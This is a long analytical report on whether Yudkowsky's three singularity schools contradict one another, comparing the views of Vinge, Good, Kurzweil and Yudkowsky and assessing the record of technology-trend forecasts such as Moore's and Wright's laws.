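# The Three Singularity Schools: Do Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion Contradict One Another?

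## What are the three schools, and what contradiction is alleged?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technical progress, above all the creation of minds smarter than human ones, changes human life beyond recognition. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that kept accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term in the literature, including growth that speeds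 up, growth that peaks and then slows, and a limit to prediction. He adds that people have wrongly inferred from the name that something must become infinite, which hardly anyone in the debate believes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), reduced these meanings to three. He first presented them at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco in early September 2007. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported from the meeting that Yudkowsky described three schools of thought and concluded: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." The written version followed on the institute's blog, where it is archived under 30 September (MIRI, 2007). It adds that the three schools, in their ambitious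 forms, tend to contradict each other. This claim, which does not appear in Bailey's account, is the subject of this report.

Yudkowsky wrote his short text for MIRI (2007) out of irritation that people were mixing three separate theses into "Singularity paste". He thought it even worse when readers picked up none of the theses from press coverage and concluded that some nerds were expecting an apocalypse. He required a school to have premises and a conclusion, so he rejected an older definition of the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest. That definition came from the FAQ of the Extropians, a technology-minded movement of the 1990s. He objected that nothing follows from it and that nothing apart from the definition makes the moment interesting.

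Each school has a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim. Here are all six, shortened, with the advocates Yudkowsky names.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technology feeds on itself and speeds up: change is faster now than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. That makes it possible to put fairly exact dates on future technologies and on milestones such as the creation of AI. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
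| Event horizon | For a hundred thousand years humans have been the smartest minds on the planet, and human brains produced all progress. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, through AI or brain-computer interfaces. The resulting future will differ in kind from the present, and not just in its gadgets. | To know what a superhuman intelligence would do, you would have to be at least as smart yourself. The future after the creation of such an intelligence is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
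| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, the loop closes: smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter again. | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential path. Progress moves to the timescale of transistors instead of neurons and creates superintelligence, minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it reaches physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

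Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could make them yourself and play as well as it does. A weaker player therefore cannot predict its moves. The strong claim extends this reasoning from chess moves to everything that happens once superhuman minds exist.

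The strong intelligence explosion claim requires a chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and the chain would die out after a total of ten improvements, including the first. If the average were 1.1, each round would be larger than the last, the twenty-fifth round after the first would be more than ten times its size, and the process would end only when something ran out. The core claim is only that a feedback loop exists, so it can be true even if the loop dies out. Under the strong claim, the average is above one and stays there long enough to reach superintelligence.

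The core claims support each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell out how. If technological progress speeds up further progress, smarter minds will probably arrive sooner than people would guess by extrapolating from their own lifetimes. Those minds would in turn speed up progress. A world with both accelerating progress and smarter minds is more likely to be strange than a world with neither. These links do not depend on a specific date, a smooth curve or a runaway loop.

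### Moore's law and the forecast for 2099

The argument for contradiction starts from Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about two years in the usual version. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from philosophy?*, used a variant for processor speed, with a doubling every 18 months or so. Such growth is exponential, which in Bostrom's definition means that the growth rate is proportional to the size already reached. As a formula,

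X(t) = X₀ × 2^(t/T),

where X₀ is the starting amount, t the time that has passed and T the doubling time. The doubling time never changes. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024. From 2007 to 2099, an 18-month doubling time gives about 61 doublings, a factor of roughly three billion billion.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Sandberg discusses a simple equation from growth economics that covers both cases:

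dX/dt = gX^φ,

where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock of knowledge speeds up further growth. With φ = 1 the result is exponential. With any φ above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ = 2, for example, and the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine, the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. No real quantity does this. But Sandberg argues that such an equation might still describe growth well for a while, until some factor that the equation leaves out takes over.

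Yudkowsky argues in a single sentence that a forecaster contradicts two other strong claims by extending "our existing version of Moore's Law" past the threshold (the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence first comes into being) to make a prediction for 2099.

Under the strong event horizon claim, nobody can outguess minds smarter than their own. Computing in 2099 would depend on choices made by such minds, so a forecaster's number for that year might be right, but the forecaster would have no good reason to be confident in it.

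The other is the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that the forecast is too slow. Human researchers and engineers produced the existing curve while thinking at human speed, but Yudkowsky expects smarter-than-human minds to work at the speed of transistors. By Bailey's account, he said at the Summit that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's worth of thinking every 31 seconds. At that rate, the 18 months of human work behind one doubling would take about 47 seconds if a doubling required only thought. It also requires factories and experiments, which is presumably why Yudkowsky mentions nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) alongside the smarter minds.

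This sentence addresses two of the three pairs of claims: accelerating change against the event horizon, and accelerating change against the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gives no argument that the event horizon and the intelligence explosion contradict each other, although his verdict covers "all three strong claims". He may have been thinking that anyone who says the loop will produce superintelligence is already saying something about what happens after the threshold, but he doesn't write this down.

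### What "contradict" could mean

People use "contradict" for more than one relation between claims, and it makes a difference here which one Yudkowsky needs.

Two claims are inconsistent if they cannot both be true. "The bakery was shut all Sunday" and "Anna bought a loaf at the bakery counter on Sunday afternoon" are inconsistent. Both could be false, though, if the bakery was open and Anna stayed at home, so refuting one does not establish the other.

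Claims in tension can both be true, but each makes the other less likely. For example, "Anna trained for only two weeks" is in tension with "Anna ran the marathon in under three hours". Someone can believe both without contradicting themselves, but they need to explain how both could be true (perhaps Anna used to be a professional runner).

"Anna was born in March" and "the bridge is closed for repairs" are independent, because learning that one is true doesn't make the other more or less likely. "The pavement is wet" and "people are coming in with umbrellas" are mutually supporting, because each makes the other more likely without guaranteeing it.

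In terms of probability, write P(A) for the probability of a claim A and P(A | B) for its probability once B is known to be true. Leaving aside claims that are certain or impossible on their own, the relations are:

- inconsistent: P(A and B) = 0
- in tension: P(A | B) is lower than P(A), but not zero
- independent: P(A | B) = P(A)
- mutually supporting: P(A | B) is higher than P(A)

Support and tension are always mutual, because if B raises or lowers the probability of A, then A raises or lowers the probability of B by the same factor.

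Yudkowsky's remark at the Summit fits the last relation, in which the schools support each other without implying each other. His written verdict on the strong claims is harder to classify, because he says only that they "tend to contradict each other", and two fully stated claims are either inconsistent or they aren't. He may have meant that the strong claims are in tension, in which case a person could believe all three but would have to explain the tension. Or he may have meant that most detailed versions of them are inconsistent, while some careful wording could avoid the contradiction. In that case, a person who wanted to believe all three would have to find that wording.

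In the sentence about 2099, Yudkowsky says without any such hedge that "you are contradicting" the other two. But he is addressing someone who extends the existing version of one particular law, which is a narrower position than the strong claim of accelerating change. The strong claim in the table is that technological change follows smooth curves, *typically* exponential ones. Someone could accept that without expecting today's doubling time to hold for the rest of the century. A smooth curve that steepened at the threshold would seem to fit the wording too. The strong intelligence explosion claim is worded just as loosely, since a path that is "not necessarily" smooth and exponential might still be both. If Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound, one forecast is inconsistent with two claims, but it takes further argument to show that the claims themselves conflict.

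### Bostrom's three-way split of 1998

Yudkowsky was not the first to analyze the idea of a singularity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, frustrated that conversations about it never stayed on one topic for long, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The effort only partly worked. Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen, replied on the list to Hanson's complaint that many people see big, fast change coming but few agree "on what that is or why they think that" (quoted in Yudkowsky, *Re: Singularity*, 1998).

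The philosopher Nick Bostrom was another of the thirteen, and his comment later reappeared in a book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. He found that "singularity" referred to at least three distinct things. Verticality is progress speeding up so much that its graph would be almost vertical. Superintelligence is the arrival of greater-than-human intellects. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody could have knowledge of the world after the singularity, which is much stronger than saying that we happen to know little about it.

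To Bostrom, Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and only Unpredictability failed, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. He also had a practical reason for keeping Unpredictability out of the definition. Anyone convinced of it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the results of their actions.

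Bostrom (1997) had raised a related objection the year before in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Black Goo*. He was replying to a writer who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He pointed out that under this definition, whether a singularity occurs depends on the observer. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about what lies beyond that point, he said, there would be no singularity for him, however explosive the change. He suggested calling the writer's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change itself.

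Sandberg credits Bostrom with first noting the three main groupings that Yudkowsky later discussed, but the two lists don't match exactly. Bostrom's Verticality is an outcome, very fast progress, which could come from a long exponential curve or a runaway loop. Yudkowsky's schools are arguments about why such things would happen, and two of his three strong claims differ on the cause. Bostrom also raised no objection to believing all three of his claims at once, and treated them as a conjunction, any part of which might be false. The contradiction that Yudkowsky alleges requires a curve exact enough to put dates on, which Bostrom's list doesn't include. Vinge's commitment was also looser than the conjunction suggests. In his reply to Bostrom, he described Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

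## Did the people named for each school hold its strong claim?

LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, later cut his list of advocates to one per school: Kurzweil for accelerating change, Vinge for the event horizon and Good for the intelligence explosion. The writers' own texts are much more mixed, though the list makes the schools look like three rival parties.

### Vinge's curve, runaway and wall

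In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) started from the acceleration of technology, which he called "the central feature of this century". He listed four ways it might produce minds smarter than human ones. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" along with their users, people could merge so closely with computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he wrote that progress in hardware "has followed an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades".

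He took his date from that curve. He expected smarter-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a specific range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge, who is listed only under the event horizon, therefore used the accelerating change school's method, though loosely. Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs, and Vinge reported wide disagreement about this at a 1992 workshop. Some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in 15 years and the second in 50. Vinge added that if the pessimists were right, there might never be a singularity,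 because hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s when nobody could automate the design work it depended on.

Vinge then argued that once smarter minds drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still smarter minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He quoted Good's argument and said that Good "has captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but he used "exponential" loosely, because growth whose steps keep getting shorter is faster than exponential.

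Vinge wrote that science fiction writers, whose job is to imagine what technology may do, "felt an opaque wall across the future" and found that their "most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable". He said he had only analogies to offer for the first month or two after the Singularity, such as the rise of humankind among the animals.

In this account the three ideas apply to different periods. The hardware curve runs up to the threshold, the intelligence explosion starts there, and what follows can't be predicted. Vinge doesn't extend the curve beyond the threshold, so he avoids the forecast for 2099 that Yudkowsky objected to.

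The "opaque wall" in Vinge's essay describes what other writers felt, and elsewhere in the essay he guesses at what lies beyond it. He distinguishes "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which is better in kind. (A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight.) He thought that our "best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about the strong kind, and he offered some. Minds would communicate at very high bandwidth, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Humans might become extinct, and artificial minds, some of them very humanlike, might fill the niches where human-level work was still useful. These guesses could all be wrong, but he thought some guesses were better than others, so he didn't believe that the future was absolutely unpredictable.

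Vinge restated the point more mildly in Hanson's 1998 discussion. In his slides for the Accelerating Change conference (Vinge, 2005), he said only that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is weaker than the strong event horizon claim, which does not treat unpredictability as a matter of degree.

In the same slides he treated it as an assumption that hardware would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades, and described how this might still not lead to a singularity. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely non-catastrophic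 future.

Vinge was more inclined to believe in a runaway. He saw reasons to regard a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than 100 hours, as plausible or even likely. Of the three strong claims, the intelligence explosion is therefore the one he came closest to holding throughout, though Yudkowsky doesn't list him under that school.

### Good's argument and his forecast

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences:

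1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

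Step 3 is reasonable. If humans designed the first machine and it is far better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to improve on their work. The core claim, that a feedback loop exists, follows from this.

Step 4 is the strong claim, and the first three steps don't establish it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly. Whether they do depends on how much harder machines become to improve as they get better, and the argument contains no premise about that. Human intelligence would be far behind in either case, but only because step 1 defines the first machine as far ahead of it.

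Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Since he gave only better-than-even odds, one miss doesn't prove that the odds were wrong, though it is some evidence against them. The miss doesn't affect his argument, because no step contains a date.

He believed that the designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Much of his article is about how groups of brain cells might represent meanings and memories. You could not use a smooth hardware curve to predict when scientists will work that out, so his forecast is not an example of accelerating change's strong claim.

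Good doesn't fit the strong event horizon claim either. He opened his article with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Anyone who believes this must think that humans have better prospects with such a machine than without it, which is a prediction about life after the threshold. Good's proviso about docility makes the good outcome conditional, but he still assumes that we can say something about what the outcome depends on.

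Vinge objected that Good had not followed his idea to its "most disturbing consequences". He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This may well be right, but it is itself a prediction about how superhuman minds would behave.

### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil fits his school best. He made the core claim of accelerating change at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He called the ordinary expectation of steady change the "intuitive linear" view and argued that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. By his estimate, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

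He also held the strong claim, and his curve was steeper than the usual version of Moore's law. By his count, computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) therefore expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and the singularity to arrive around 2045. A machine passes the Turing test if human judges who exchange text messages with it can't tell it from a person.

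AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, uses Kurzweil's book to reconstruct how he arrived at 2045 (*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times that amount of money. Each year's new machines would then match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged the early-2030s milestone too small to count as a singularity and the mid-2040s one large enough.

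AI Impacts objects that a factor of a billion is arbitrary, and that it's unclear why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't already be profoundly disruptive. I think this objection is correct, since a hardware curve only shows when a given amount of computing will be available. Kurzweil had to decide separately what that amount would do, and choosing the first milestone instead of the second would have moved his date by more than a decade. His date also depended on software being ready in time. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially and that working models of the brain followed close behind, but AI Impacts points out that he never estimated how many years this would take.

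The calculation also assumes faster growth than his later figures support. It requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which is about 30 doublings in 13 to 15 years, or one every five or six months. Kurzweil could expect this in 2005 because he believed that the doubling time was shrinking. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, however, Kurzweil (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and that the doubling time was about sixteen months. By his figures, the doubling time had lengthened from the one year he gave in 2001. At that rate, 30 doublings starting in the early 2030s would take 40 years and end in the 2070s.

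He kept both dates anyway. He may no longer rely on the old calculation, because in 2024 he described the singularity as a merger with AI that expands human intelligence millions of times, which is a different measure from a billion times all human brains. If so, he needs a new argument for the singularity's date, because the old curve alone doesn't support it.

The forecast for 2029 has found more support among other forecasters. When Kurzweil first published it in 1999, many observers thought the milestone would never come. He reports that in May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, matched his date exactly, and that it later moved as early as 2026 for a time, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

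Yudkowsky also names John Smart and Alvin Toffler for this school. Kurzweil credits Smart with describing the singularity as the inevitable result of "MEST compression", the idea that technology does more and more with less matter, energy, space and time. That idea gives acceleration a direction but not a date. Toffler is best known for *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller about the strain on people when change comes too fast for them. This is close to the core claim, and Yudkowsky perhaps put a question mark after Toffler's name because he was unsure whether Toffler's view went any further.

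### Kurzweil's event horizon

Kurzweil, too, compares the singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light or other signal can reach an outside observer. In 2001 he acknowledged that some people think it impossible to look past the "event horizon" of the singularity, but he disagreed. He thought humans have enough power of abstraction "to make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". He had found it difficult to look beyond this horizon when he finished his first book in the 1980s, but felt able to after thinking about it for twenty more years.

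In 2005 Kurzweil kept this passage almost unchanged and said that looking beyond the horizon was "difficult, although not impossible". He then described at some length what he expected there. By the end of the century, he wrote, most of our civilization's intelligence would be nonbiological and "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence". This intelligence would still count as human, because it would grow out of human civilization, and it would eventually spread through the universe.

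These are forecasts for the period after the threshold, and one of them is for nearly the same date as Yudkowsky's sentence about 2099. Anyone who holds the strong event horizon claim has to reject them.

Yudkowsky also complained that such forecasts are too slow because they assume researchers who think at human speed. This complaint applies less well to Kurzweil, who did not make that assumption. He imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. They would use the time to make themselves even smarter. He expected machines to improve their own designs in a cycle that "will become faster and faster", and he said that his formula for acceleration predicted exactly this.

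So he accepted the core claim of the intelligence explosion and most of its strong claim, including progress at machine speed and minds vastly more powerful than ours. He disagreed with Vinge about the shape of the curve. He expected the change to feel like a rupture to unenhanced humans, but thought growth rates would stay finite and the curve would have no break.

By 2024 Kurzweil sounded a little more like the event horizon school. He wrote that he used the word "singularity" because it "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift", and that we "cannot say with confidence" what life will be like afterwards. But he tied this inability to our current level of intelligence, and expected people to enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up. He can therefore answer the strong event horizon claim by granting that you need to be as smart as a superhuman mind to predict it, and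 adding that many of us will be. This answer doesn't help anyone making forecasts today, without an enhanced mind.

### Yudkowsky in 1998 and 2007

In 2007 Yudkowsky listed himself as an advocate of only the intelligence explosion. In his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion, he had come close to holding two of the strong claims.

He wrote then that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". In the first stage, which might last a generation, slightly superhuman minds would speed up progress and disrupt society. In the second, an AI able to rewrite itself would take off, and the whole process might be over in a fraction of a second. This is the strong intelligence explosion claim in an extreme form.

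He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He admitted, "I can't model the Singularity," and argued that when people imagine the future, they change one thing and carry over everything else by default. Those defaults rest on evolution, on physics at the everyday scale and on the conflicts of mortal beings, and he expected none of these to survive. He thought nobody should argue about life after the singularity unless they could program the argument into an AI that started with no assumptions.

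In 1998 he argued that human assumptions would stop applying, which leaves room for a prediction that doesn't use them. The Deep Blue argument that he gave for the event horizon school in 2007 was instead that a weaker mind can't predict a stronger one. So in 1998 he was near the strong claim without quite stating it.

He also predicted that the Earth and Sun would be "reshaped into computing elements". He thought the singularity was a good thing because superintelligent beings would be better than humans at finding out what is good and more likely to act on it. He allowed that he could be wrong, but he was confident enough to declare that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. He would have had no basis for this confidence if he could say nothing about what superhuman minds would do.

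Dates mattered less to him. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target, not a prediction. He guessed the same range as Vinge, 2005 to 2030, and added that the singularity would come when people made it.

The 2007 text doesn't mention this history or say outright that he had given up the idea of a horizon. But by then his institute's main project was to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would stay good for humans as it grew smarter, which makes sense only if we can predict something about what happens after the threshold from choices made before it. In 1998 he had called it "a hideously bad idea to program an AI with arbitrary goals" and had trusted a sufficiently intelligent AI to find the right ones. He had also helped to blend the schools into the "Singularity paste" he later complained about.

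The table compares each of the four writers' main text with the six claims. The strong event horizon claim is the only one that none of them holds consistently, so a contradiction involving it is more likely to be within one writer's work than between two schools.

| Claim | Vinge, 1993 | Good, 1965 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Yudkowsky, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change, core | Makes it | Not part of his argument | Makes it | Makes it |
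| Accelerating change, strong | Uses a curve to date the threshold within 25 years | Not part of his argument | Makes it | Declines to predict a date |
| Event horizon, core | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it |
| Event horizon, strong | Suggests it, then offers guesses | Implicitly rejects it | Rejects it | Comes close, then makes predictions |
| Intelligence explosion, core | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it | Makes it |
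| Intelligence explosion, strong | Makes it, if machine intelligence is possible | Makes it | Makes most of it, on a smooth curve | Makes it |

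## How far ahead can technology curves be predicted?

Of the four writers, only Kurzweil clearly held the strong claim of accelerating change, so his argument is a good place to start. The claim has three parts: progress is smooth, its curve is typically exponential, and forecasters can use the curve to date future technologies. Any of these can fail on its own. Share prices can grow exponentially over a century and still jump around from year to year. A new flu spreads along a smooth curve that is exponential only at first. Even with a perfect exponential curve for chip speeds, forecasters can't date a machine that can hold a conversation unless they know how fast a chip it needs.

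### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called his general thesis the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay he derived it for computing from a small model, in which V is computing speed per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because better computers help people to design better computers: dW/dt = c₂V.

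Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially.

The first step works only if computing speed is exactly proportional to knowledge. In the same model, speed would grow linearly if it rose with the square root of knowledge, and would reach infinity at a finite date if it rose with the square. Kurzweil in effect assumed that φ is 1 in the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, which Sandberg discusses. He thought this was conservative, since innovations multiply each other's effects, but he gave no reason why the true value should be close to 1.

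The second step assumes that computers set the pace of research on computers. This is plausible for chip design today but hard to believe for 1910. Mechanical calculators can have contributed very little to the design of better calculators, yet by Kurzweil's count speed per dollar was already doubling every three years. Something other than this feedback loop must have driven the early part of his curve.

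To explain why the doubling time then shrank, Kurzweil added a third step. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which itself grows exponentially. This is his "double" exponential. (The last formula he printed has t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his equations do lead to a double exponential, so this looks like a slip in the algebra.)

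The third step assumes that spending can keep outgrowing the economy. Suppose computing takes 1% of world output, and spending on it grows by 20% a year while the economy grows by 3%. After about thirty years, computing would take up the whole economy. Spending could keep growing at that rate only if computing made the economy grow much faster.

The law of accelerating returns contains nearly the same feedback loop as the core claim of the intelligence explosion, but with computers in place of minds. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, expected progress to keep accelerating "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". His disagreement with the intelligence explosion school must therefore be about how strong the feedback is.

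None of the three steps explains why the curve should be smooth, so Kurzweil relied on a separate argument about S-curves. A specific method, such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its limit. Companies then put money into alternatives, and one of them takes over. In the 1950s, engineers reached the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes, and by about 1960 transistors already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing since 1890. In 2001, he expected the fifth, Moore's law, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to replace it.

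*The real cost of sequencing*, an article about the computing needs of genetics, also describes decades-long exponential trends as the sum of several S-curves. It adds that chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, which is another reason for the smoothness. A trend will look smoother if an industry uses it as a schedule. Keeping to the schedule has become expensive, since the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years.

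The curve continues only if each method has a successor ready. Five methods give only four transitions, which is little evidence that a fifth will follow.

### A smooth curve that pointed to infinity

Kurzweil also supported his law with a list of milestones that runs from the formation of the galaxy to the discovery of how DNA works. The gaps between them shrink steadily, and he called the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to one of these lists and found that a different formula described it almost perfectly:

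milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

This works out at about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. But the curve, one of the smoothest in Kurzweil's book, is hyperbolic rather than exponential. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, and it reaches infinity in 2029. Someone who took it literally would expect two milestones on the scale of the industrial revolution in 2028 alone. Korotayev doesn't, and thinks the date more likely marks the point at which global development starts to slow down.

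People who list the most important events in history are likely to include more events from recent times, because they know more about them, so the gaps between events would tend to shrink towards the present even if nothing had accelerated.

A formula of the same type has already failed, and it described something that people can count. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation for world population in *Science*:

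N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a curve to estimates of past world population. The curve matched those estimates very well and reached infinity on the date in the title. The actual population on that date will be about 8.3 billion.

The formula failed because it needs world population growth to speed up for ever, whereas growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has slowed since. Yet in 1990 the formula gave 5.0 billion people, and the real number was 5.3 billion. It was still roughly right in 2000, with 6.9 billion against 6.1 billion, but for 2020 it gives 27 billion against a real figure of 7.8 billion. For about thirty years, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula was working, although growth had stopped speeding up within a decade of its publication.

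### How the errors grow

The best evidence for the strong claim comes from more ordinary technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by "hindcasting", which meant fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

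Wright's law forecast costs best, and Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall exponentially with time, was slightly less accurate. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 article on the cost of aeroplanes, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Nagy and colleagues dropped one formula that combined the two laws because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

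They found that many technologies besides computers improved exponentially, though most did so more slowly. This supports the exponential part of the claim for a wider range of technologies than Kurzweil later claimed. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) restricted his law to information technologies and gave razors as an example of something outside it.

Moore's law and Wright's law did almost equally well because production also tended to grow exponentially. If the total produced doubles every few years, a steady fall in cost with each doubling looks the same as a steady fall each year. The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly grew faster, because costs would then fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate under Moore's. The data contained too few such cases to show whether progress depends on the passing of time or on the amount of work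 people do. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one law's forecast was far too optimistic or pessimistic, the other's usually was too, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation of a forecast.

How large are the errors? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

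K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is how many past yearly changes the forecaster has used. The τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend, and it takes over in long forecasts.

They tested this on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but were larger throughout because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Adding a single parameter for this correlation, θ = 0.63, was enough to make the formula match the errors. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

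With the extra parameter, the variance becomes K²A/(1 + θ²), where

A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. K was 0.15 and m was 33. For a forecast ten years ahead, A is about 32.9. Dividing A by 1 + θ², or 1.40, and taking the square root gives 4.85. Multiplying that by K gives a standard deviation of 0.73. Two standard deviations, which cover about 95% of outcomes, are 1.46 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4.3 in either direction. The middle forecast for 2023 is $0.30 per watt, so the band runs from $0.07 to $1.29.

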